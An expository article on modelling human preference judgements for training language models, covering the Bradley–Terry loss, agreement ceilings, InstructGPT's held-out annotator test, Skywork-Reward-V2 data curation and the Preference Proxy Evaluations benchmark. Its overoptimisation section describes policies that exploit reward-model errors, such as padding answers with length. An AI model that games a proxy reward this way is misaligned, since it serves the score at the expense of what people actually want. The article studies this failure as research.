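# Modelling human preference judgements to predict future evaluations of model outputs

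## How a model learns to predict human judgements

Preference modelling means fitting a statistical model to people's choices between options to estimate what they would choose between options they have not seen. Ernst Zermelo published its central formula in 1929 to rate the playing strength of competitors, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula's use through psychology, voting and sport before it reached machine learning.

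Developers of language models began modelling human preferences because a model in training produces far more text than anyone could pay people to read. They ask people to judge a sample of outputs, fit a *reward model* to the answers, and use it to score the rest. This works only to the extent that judgements of the sample predict judgements of other outputs, by other people and at later dates.

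### Preference pairs and the people who label them

The model learns from *preference pairs*, each of which contains a prompt, two outputs, and a record of which output an annotator preferred. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model built by the AI company Anthropic. At each turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. Workers on a separate task tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* reply, so a record that a worker preferred one reply means little without the instructions that worker was given.

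Other developers collect judgements from different groups of people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used labels from about 40 hired contractors. Ordinary users also supply labels when they choose which of two chatbot answers they prefer. For *TASTE* (2026), Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues paid ten professional designers roughly $90 an hour to compare AI-generated posters, logos and flyers. A model fitted to one group's judgements learns primarily to predict how that group would judge.

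Annotators are asked to compare outputs because people score them on different scales and may not apply their own scale consistently, even though a score out of five would carry more information. The designers in *TASTE* compared images and also flagged each one for "hallucinations" (elements that departed from the prompt) as none, minor or major. The share of "major" flags ranged from 3% to 26% across designers, which Zhu and colleagues attributed more to differences in strictness than to disagreement about which images had failed badly. Comparisons cancel out strictness because a strict judge is strict with both images in a pair. In their data, though, agreement was only modestly higher for the rankings than for the flags. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.19 for the rankings, and 0.141 and 0.165 for the flags in the two groups of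 designers.

Comparisons also leave out how much better the winner was. Some interfaces let annotators rate this on a scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better", but developers usually reduce the rating to a plain win before training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) recounts that Meta used the size of the preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, where it no longer helped much. Lambert also points out that the winner may not be good, because both answers may be wrong and the annotator may have picked the less wrong one.

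### From choices to scores

Suppose every output has a hidden strength, some positive number, and suppose the chance that people prefer A to B is A's share of their combined strength. With strengths p and q:

P(A preferred to B) = p / (p + q)

An output three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. Strengths have to stay positive, which is inconvenient for a neural network that can output any number at all, so write p = exp(a) and q = exp(b), where the scores a and b can take any value. Dividing top and bottom by exp(a) gives

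P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the score difference a − b. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's.

The same formula also follows from a more psychological model. In each comparison, every output's score picks up some random noise, and the annotator chooses the output with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry. On this reading, the score is the stable part of an output's appeal, and the noise must account for everything else, including mood, inattention and differences between annotators.

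Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its pairs. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the sum into a quantity to minimise. For a single pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen output − score of the rejected output)

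If two outputs have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) is 0.69, so the model predicts that 69% of judgements will favour the first output. If the annotator chooses the first output, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If they choose the second, the loss is 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the output the annotator did not choose. The gradient is therefore more than twice as large when the annotator makes the less expected choice (0.69 against 0.31).

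Adding 10 to both scores gives 11.2 and 10.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the prediction and the loss don't change. (Doubling both scores does change the prediction, to 83%, because the difference becomes 1.6.) Since annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a piece of tax advice that scores 2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that with purely relative scores, a developer has no trustworthy threshold above which an answer is good enough.

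When several people label the same pair, the average loss is smallest when the model's prediction matches their vote share. If 70 people in 100 choose A, the best prediction is 0.70, which requires a score difference of about 0.85. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states more generally that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions, from the labels to the model's predictions. A well-fitted reward model therefore estimates the proportion of annotators who would choose A.

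### A language model with one number for an output

Zermelo's model gives each player a separate strength, which can't be estimated until that player has played. A reward model replaces the list of strengths with a function that takes text as input, so it can score an output that no person has judged.

Developers usually build this function from a language model, often one already trained to follow instructions. They add a single linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the text into one number. The text contains the prompt and one output, and the number is that output's score. During training, the model scores the chosen and rejected outputs separately, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert reports that developers most often train for a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

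One variation is the *LLM judge*, which needs no extra layer and no fitting to preference pairs. The developer shows an ordinary language model both outputs and asks which is better. Another is the reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, which assigns a probability to each possible rating instead of predicting a single number, so it can represent an output that some people love and others dislike.

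Developers use the scores to train language models and to choose among their outputs. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the *policy*, generates outputs and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring outputs more likely, typically with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. In *best-of-N selection*, the policy generates N outputs for the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with a constant times the difference between the policy's and the starting model's log-probabilities of the output. All three methods favour outputs with high predicted scores, even when the predictions are wrong. Strong enough optimisation leads to *overoptimisation*,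 where predicted scores keep rising while people's actual opinion of the outputs stalls or falls.

### What the formula takes for granted

The Bradley–Terry model allows only two outcomes, a preference for A or a preference for B. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models add a third, and some interfaces offer a tie button, but much preference data comes from forms that require a choice. If the votes on a pair split evenly, everyone may be wavering, half the population may firmly prefer A and the other half B, or nobody may care and people may be choosing at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that single, anonymous, forced votes cannot distinguish these cases, however many a developer collects. A "no preference" option reveals the indifference, and asking the same person the same question twice reveals the firm camps. A developer would want to average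 out the wavering but model the camps separately.

Scores also impose an order. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, the score differences add up to 1.6, and the model must predict that A beats C 83% of the time. No set of scores can describe a cycle like rock–paper–scissors. Individuals may be fairly consistent. Each designer in *TASTE* made all six comparisons among four images, and Zhu and colleagues found no cycles in the released data, though their interface kept presenting pairs until the designer's ranking was settled, which probably encouraged consistent answers. But a group's preferences can form a cycle even when every member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three outputs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

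A developer can give up the ordering and estimate each pair's probability directly, but this means estimating more quantities. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, while ten scores contain only nine free numbers, and every comparison involving an output helps to estimate its score. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) finds that, for K outputs and the same number of labels, the upper bound on error is larger for an unrestricted, pair-by-pair estimator than for a score-based one, by a factor that grows as the square root of K. The comparison assumes that true scores exist, which is the point in dispute, but it helps to explain why scalar scores are still used.

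The most important assumption for predicting people's judgements is that everyone shares one scale. Suppose a population is divided into two equal camps, one scoring A 2 points above B and the other scoring B 2 points above A. Each person will choose their camp's favourite 88% of the time. A *pooled reward model*, fitted to everyone's votes without regard to who cast them, learns a difference of zero and predicts a 50% chance of either choice for each person. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models that give each camp its own scores, and note that these are notoriously hard to analyse. A *personalised reward model* goes further by making the score depend on who is judging. Lambert also notes that preferences drift over time and may shift even within a long labelling session, while the loss treats every judgement as independent of the last.

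### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the predictor names the output the person preferred. Guessing gives 50%. The measure is easy to misread because it depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, that scored 93.8% on the benchmark RewardBench and 56.6% on the preference part of another, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Some of that gap may reflect test material that leaked into training data, a known problem with RewardBench. Some of it arises because a pair with one sound answer and one broken answer is easier to judge than a pair of decent answers that differ in style.

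*Log loss* is the training loss computed on held-out pairs, and it takes confidence into account. A predictor that always answers 50% has a log loss of 0.69. One that gives 99% to the wrong output has a loss of 4.6 on that pair. Log loss cannot reach zero where people disagree. If 70% of annotators choose A, even a perfect forecast of 0.70 has an expected loss of 0.61.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, then among all the pairs where it predicted 70%, about 70% of the judgements go the predicted way. A predictor can be well calibrated but of little use. For example, one that assigns 50% to every pair is perfectly calibrated if the outputs are in random order.

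The choice of test label affects how well calibrated a predictor appears. If the votes on every pair split 70 to 30, a predictor that correctly predicts the split gives the majority choice a 70% probability each time. Measured against the *majority* label, that choice is always right, so the predictor looks underconfident by 30 points. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) makes this argument about classifiers in general. For preference data, the fair comparison is with individual votes or the vote share.

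### The agreement ceiling

When people disagree, a predictor that doesn't know who is judging can't match all of their judgements. The *agreement ceiling* is the highest accuracy such a predictor can reach. How often annotators agree with one another determines this ceiling only to within a range.

For a given pair of outputs, let m be the share of annotators who choose the more popular one, so m lies between 0.5 and 1. A predictor that doesn't know which annotator is judging does best by choosing the more popular output, and is right with probability m. Two annotators drawn at random both choose that output with probability m² and both choose the other with probability (1 − m)², so they agree with probability m² + (1 − m)².

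It helps to work with the popular output's lead, d = 2m − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. In terms of d:

best accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

agreement between two annotators = (1 + d²) / 2

Saravanan and colleagues use the same algebra, but give the lead a sign to show which output is ahead. If annotators agree on 63% of the pairs in a test, the average of d² over all the pairs must be 0.26. The ceiling, however, depends on the average of d, which can take many values when the average of d² is 0.26.

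Because d lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than d², so the average of d is at least 0.26 and the ceiling is at least 63%. The ceiling is exactly 63% when 26% of the pairs are unanimous and the other 74% are evenly split. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the average of d is at most the square root of 0.26, about 0.51, and the ceiling is at most about 75.5%. It reaches this maximum when every pair splits 75.5 to 24.5. An agreement rate of 63% is therefore consistent with any ceiling in this range, and only collecting several votes per pair can narrow it.

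Agreement rates in this region occur in practice. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports how often crowdworkers agreed when they gave one overall preference and when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. The formula above converts each rate into a range for the ceiling.

| What annotators judged | Agreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall preference | 61.65% | 61.7% | 74.1% |
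| Helpfulness alone | 69.00% | 69.0% | 80.8% |
| Safety alone | 66.53% | 66.5% | 78.7% |

Some of the disagreement over the single label probably came from people weighing two qualities differently, so a predictor can learn more from answers to a narrower question.

Accuracy figures mean little without a ceiling to compare them with. On *TASTE*, a small network that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1% accuracy. That is a little under half the distance from the 50% expected from guessing to the single-rater ceiling, which they put at 74.1%, though they describe the result as approaching the ceiling.

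Small panels also make the ceiling look higher than it is. If five people each toss a coin, the majority share averages 69%, because the narrowest possible split is three to two, yet the true ceiling for predicting coin tosses is 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which deals with emotion labels, avoids using the same annotators to estimate and test the ceiling. It divides each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one and tests on the other.

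A predictor that knows who is judging can reach a higher accuracy. The same algebra gives its limit, with agreement between strangers replaced by a person's *self-consistency*, the rate at which they repeat their own answer. If people repeat their answers 85% of the time, and judge afresh each time rather than from memory, the limit is between 85% and about 92%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between how often strangers disagree and how often a person disagrees with themselves measures exactly how much of the disagreement is lasting. That difference is how much a personalised model can improve on a pooled one.

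### Which future judgements?

The claim that a reward model "predicts human preferences" does not specify which data the developer held back for testing. The easiest test uses new pairs from the same source, with the same annotators, models and period. This test can be too easy because several pairs often share one prompt. Lambert notes that such pairs are strongly correlated, so a model can score well by remembering the prompt if they are split between training and test data. Holding back all the pairs for a given prompt makes the test stricter.

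New annotators are harder to predict, because the model may have learned the habits of the annotators whose judgements it was trained on. Researchers can test this by recruiting *held-out annotators*, whose judgements are never used in training, and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the original group, as the InstructGPT team did.

Developers care most about whether a reward model still predicts human judgements after the policy changes, since they use the reward model to change the policy. Every round of training moves the outputs away from those that annotators compared, towards text the reward model has never scored. A reward model that is very accurate on last month's outputs can therefore score outputs wrongly in the next round. Bai and colleagues responded by updating both the preference model and the policy roughly every week with fresh comparisons.

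A test that trains on votes before a given day and predicts the votes after it comes closest to forecasting in the ordinary sense. The later votes involve new models, users and kinds of request, and possibly new tastes, so the test alone cannot show which of these changes caused an error.

Predicting a particular person's judgements is different from predicting a population's. The predictor needs information about that person, such as their earlier choices, their stated reasons or a description of them. The test is whether, with this information, it predicts withheld judgements by that person more accurately than a prediction made for everybody. If each person has given only a few dozen judgements, results from many people have to be pooled before a difference of two or three percentage points in accuracy can be distinguished from chance.

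## InstructGPT: a reward model tested on annotators it had not seen

OpenAI's researchers worked out most of the InstructGPT method on a narrower task, summarising Reddit posts. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two summaries of a post was better and fitted a reward model to about 64,000 answers. Annotators in an earlier project had liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, so the team trained its annotators to judge as the researchers did. Recruits labelled a shared set of pairs, sometimes with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest of them.

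Annotators agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another on 73% of the set of pairs they had labelled most, and on about 95% of pairs they had discussed. Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. To check whether the annotators' standards were drifting, the team repeated one comparison in most batches, between a baseline model's summaries and those written by Reddit users, and the results stayed roughly constant.

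Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. On summaries of news articles, which were not in its training data, the 6.7-billion-parameter version agreed with annotators 66.5% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (66.9%). Accuracy was lower, about 62%, when both summaries came from a policy already trained on human feedback, though people also find such pairs hard to judge. The model also scored longer summaries too highly. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

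### Forty contractors and their instructions

For InstructGPT, OpenAI moved from summaries to almost any prompt its customers submitted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how the researchers chose about 40 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own answers on the first two tasks and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the third. Because they could not legally hire by demographic group, they also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, then made the final choice subjectively.

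Contractors worked from written instructions and asked the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The instructions changed during the project, from putting helpfulness to the user first when contractors labelled the training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from judgements made under different priorities from those used to assess the finished policy. A contractor could follow the instructions both times and still choose differently. Contractors also had to guess what the customer wanted, because they were judging answers to other people's requests.

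### Turning one ranking into many pairs

OpenAI asked contractors to rank between four and nine outputs at a time instead of comparing two. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but the team dropped tied pairs before training.

The 36 pairs from a contractor's ranking of nine outputs are not independent, because the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. The researchers first shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, and the model overfitted within one pass. Each output belongs to eight pairs, so the model could update on the same text eight times and memorise that this text tends to win, which doesn't help it judge new text.

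The team solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together. The model scored each of the nine outputs once, and the training code computed a Bradley–Terry loss from each of the 36 score differences and averaged them. It then updated the model once, using that average together with those of the other prompts in the batch. Averaging also stopped a prompt with nine outputs from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. With this change, the model no longer overfitted in a single pass, and both accuracy and log loss on validation data improved greatly. The change also saved computation, because the model no longer had to process an output again for every pair.

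OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. A 175-billion-parameter version could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable.

### The five-group test

To test whether the reward model had learned more than the habits of particular contractors, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups. They trained a model on four groups' judgements, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. They ran the procedure with three random seeds.

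| Who is compared | How often they agree |
|---|---|
| Reward model and annotators whose judgements it trained on | 72.4% ± 0.4 |
| Reward model and held-out annotators | 69.6% ± 0.9 |
| Two of the training annotators | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Two annotators from a separate, unscreened group | 77.3% ± 1.3 |

The reward model's accuracy fell by 2.8 points on held-out annotators. The drop is small, though the error margins are narrow enough that it is unlikely to be chance. A model that had mainly learned individual annotators' quirks would have lost much more accuracy, so most of what this one learned must have been a standard that the contractors shared.

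The model matched a new contractor's choice about three percentage points less often than another contractor would have. Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies an agreement ceiling, or best possible accuracy, between 72.6% and 83.6%. The model therefore achieved between 58% and 87% of the possible improvement over random guessing. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs on which annotators were unanimous and pairs on which they split, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons can't be sorted this way because they had only one label.

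It is less clear where the shared standard came from. OpenAI had selected the annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers, then given them all the same instructions and the same chat room for questions. Leaving out a fifth of them tests whether a model can predict the judgements of its training annotators' colleagues, but not how well it would predict those of people who had never read the instructions or would have failed the screening test. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

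Results from the separate group in the table partly answer this. OpenAI hired these annotators from the same vendors without screening them, and none of them produced training data. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training annotators did, and they agreed with one another more often than the screened annotators did. Screening was therefore probably not the main source of agreement, although the two groups may not have compared equally difficult pairs. But these comparisons tested the finished policy, not the reward model. OpenAI's annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and when the difference is that large, people with quite different tastes can pick the same winner. The result is weak evidence of how accurately the reward model would predict unscreened annotators' choices on closer pairs.

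OpenAI's researchers claimed only to have aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, which included themselves because they wrote the instructions. They did not argue that this was the right group. A later test on HUMAINE, a collection of judgements from members of the public, also holds out raters and comes closer to answering the broader question.

### Pooled fitting with 40 million pairs

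Developers still fit pooled reward models in much the same way, although *PEBS* (2026) objects that the average rater such a model describes matches no real rater. The amount of data and its sources have changed far more.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs that passed their curation, using only the Bradley–Terry loss. A language model had written the prompt, the outputs or both in over 99% of the full collection, and in much public data of this kind a language model also chose the preferred output.

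The first stage of curation ran for eight rounds and covered roughly a million pairs, of which people fully verified fewer than 500,000. Language models first described each pair, including the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators then corrected these descriptions and made the final decision about which output was better. They could consult search engines and language models, and had to check facts with a search engine. The team called the resulting labels "gold".

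In each round, the team tested its current reward model on the gold pairs. For each pair the model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For each pair it got right, the team retrieved fewer, depending on the model's confidence. Several LLM judges then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team trained the next version of the reward model on these "silver" labels, most of which were for the kinds of comparison that were hardest for the current one.

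The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs, with no people involved. The team trained another reward model on human-verified pairs alone. They kept a public pair if its original label matched this model's prediction and either the LLM judges or the best reward model from the first stage. The team also tried reversing the labels on rejected pairs and putting them back into the training data. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

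### Quality, quantity and what the benchmarks reward

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of preparing the data, using an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. After eight rounds of the first stage, the average benchmark scores were:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original public labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by LLM judges and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
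| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 83.0 |

More data helped only when it was curated. A model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs did no better than the one trained on the small starting set alone. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Scores kept rising as the team added more curated pairs, with the largest gain in the second stage, which supplied most of them.

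A smaller experiment measured how much each part of the human contribution helped. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two outputs, much as InstructGPT's contractors did, raised the average score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had descriptions of each pair, and to 3.2 with the full protocol, which let them use search engines and language models. These tools mostly help people work out which answer is correct. About three-quarters of the pairs in the collection concern fairly objective questions, and several of the benchmarks test correctness directly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that checking facts and running code improves scores on those benchmarks, but weaker evidence that it helps predict what people would choose unaided.

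Stiennon and colleagues had found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators were unsure about were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding. Stiennon and colleagues had trained their own annotators and were predicting the same workforce's judgements, so even a hesitant label contained some information about those judgements. Liu and colleagues started with public labels of very uneven quality and tested on benchmarks whose pairs, they say, tend to have a clear winner.

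That difference matters for predicting future judgements. Skywork had fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors. They discarded pairs when they could not tell which output was better, and prioritised objective and uncontroversial ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences. Leaving out ambiguous pairs has little effect on results from a benchmark that contains few of them, but such pairs will keep arising when people use a language model.

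The benchmark closest to ordinary human preference is the preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, which uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. The standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, built on Llama 3.1, named the visitor's choice 77.3% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter model that had previously led the open field managed 64.2%, and GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, 67.7%. (Whether such gains lead to outputs that people prefer is a separate question.)

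Liu and colleagues also trained reward models on individual public datasets. Of these, the one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes predicted Arena votes best, at 69.4%, although its average across all the benchmarks was a mediocre 61.7%. A model trained on all the public datasets combined reached only 65.5% on the Arena votes, so a modest number of votes from the population being predicted was more useful than a much larger mixture.

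### Filtering and testing in 2026

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) and *RightDiff* (2026) take the filtering further. Both train generative reward models, which write out an evaluation before choosing an output. Their training data includes an 80,000-pair Skywork collection and pairs of computer programs in which one version has a deliberately inserted bug. Both projects have a large language model evaluate each pair, and they discard the pair if the language model's choice contradicts the original label. This left *RightDiff* with about 109,000 pairs, of which it used 50,000 for initial training and 5,000 for reinforcement learning. The 5,000 were pairs that the model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. This filtering removes mistakes, but it also removes pairs on which people consistently disagree with the language model, and a reward model could learn preferences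 from those pairs that the language model doesn't already predict.

*WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on the feedback that users give during real conversations, without any annotated pairs. These models match or beat conventional ones on standard benchmarks. This approach avoids one of InstructGPT's difficulties, because the person reacting to the answer is the person who asked for it.

A large, carefully curated dataset does not guarantee accuracy on new kinds of output. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, without further training, on 291 comparisons in which one reply drew on stored memories about the user. The model agreed with people 52.9% of the time, less than the 55.0% it would have scored by always choosing the reply that did not use the memories. Accuracy also varied with the model family that wrote the replies: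 73.3% for Claude, 63.6% for GPT and 37.5% for Gemini.

The researchers traced much of the problem to the memories in the reward model's input. With the memories included, the model chose the reply that used them 81.1% of the time, compared with 45.0% for people. Removing the memories lowered the model's rate to 19.6% and raised its overall accuracy to 58.8%.

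## Preference Proxy Evaluations: whether accurate predictors lead to outputs people prefer

Developers test a reward model on existing outputs, then use it to produce new ones. InstructGPT's five-group test and Skywork-Reward-V2's benchmark results both come from existing outputs, so neither shows that people will like what a policy writes after training on a reward model's scores.

### How optimisation changes the outputs

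When best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, the winner is probably a good answer, but probably also one whose score is too high, because each reward model score combines how much people would like the answer with some error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average.

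With this kind of error, half of the apparent improvement is not real, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the outputs change. For example, suppose longer answers usually won in the training comparisons, so the reward model learned to add points for length. The policy then learns to write longer answers, eventually longer than any that annotators compared. The reward model keeps adding points even when people no longer want more text, because the training data has no comparisons that would correct the score. Gao and colleagues expect this second kind of failure to explain most of the decline they measured, and say they had seen policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

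### A gold model in place of people

Tracking the decline with real annotators would mean collecting many judgements at every stage of training, often to detect small differences. To avoid that expense, Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and evaluated the results with the gold model.

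They measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N selection this is log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms, so it grows slowly: about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N selection: gold score = d(α − βd)

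reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly it declines. Both can depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N selection (illustrative values, not fitted ones), the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.75 at d = 3, or the best of about 22,000.

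The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their scores held up better. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

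The reinforcement-learning formula also gives an estimate of the gain from fresh labels. If a developer covers the same distance in k equal rounds, fitting a new reward model for each, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which the team did not test, but it supports the weekly updates that Bai and colleagues made at Anthropic.

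One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how the proxy and gold scores can diverge. "A sponge" first ranked highest by proxy score at N = 10, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. By N = 100 the top-ranked answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, below the starting policy's average of zero. At N = 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Scores for a single question vary irregularly like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The pothole answer also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the gold model makes mistakes and the experiment treats its scores as the truth.

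*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 instead of people as the judge. It found that these methods follow the same formula as reinforcement learning, and that correcting for length during training did not remove the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data, a relationship Gao's team could not describe cleanly. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about four-fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits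 almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and returns diminish quickly on either curve. Their theory implies that a developer should let the policy's divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sought an inexpensive test that would predict how well a reward model works in training. They built two test sets, trained policies with nine reward models, and asked the public to judge the policies. The resulting benchmark is called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

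The first test set contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing answers from 20 leading models in more than 121 languages. The second, which concerns correctness, has 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following. Each prompt has 32 answers that a program can check. All 32 come from one model, so they resemble one another, as a policy's outputs do during training.

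For the training experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all 128,000 answers. For every prompt, the team paired each reward model's highest-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with a rejected answer from a randomly drawn rank, using the same rank for all nine models. They then trained a separate copy of Llama with DPO on each reward model's pairs, so the copies differed only in which reward model had supplied the preferences.

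The team put the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena from 10 to 16 September 2024. Visitors compared answers without knowing which model had written them and cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models. This was a demanding test of the reward models because it used new outputs and new votes, collected at a later date.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy on the first test set, how well it ranked that set's 20 models (Spearman correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking), and the Arena score of the policy it helped train.

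| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Ranking of 20 models | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (untouched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
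| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
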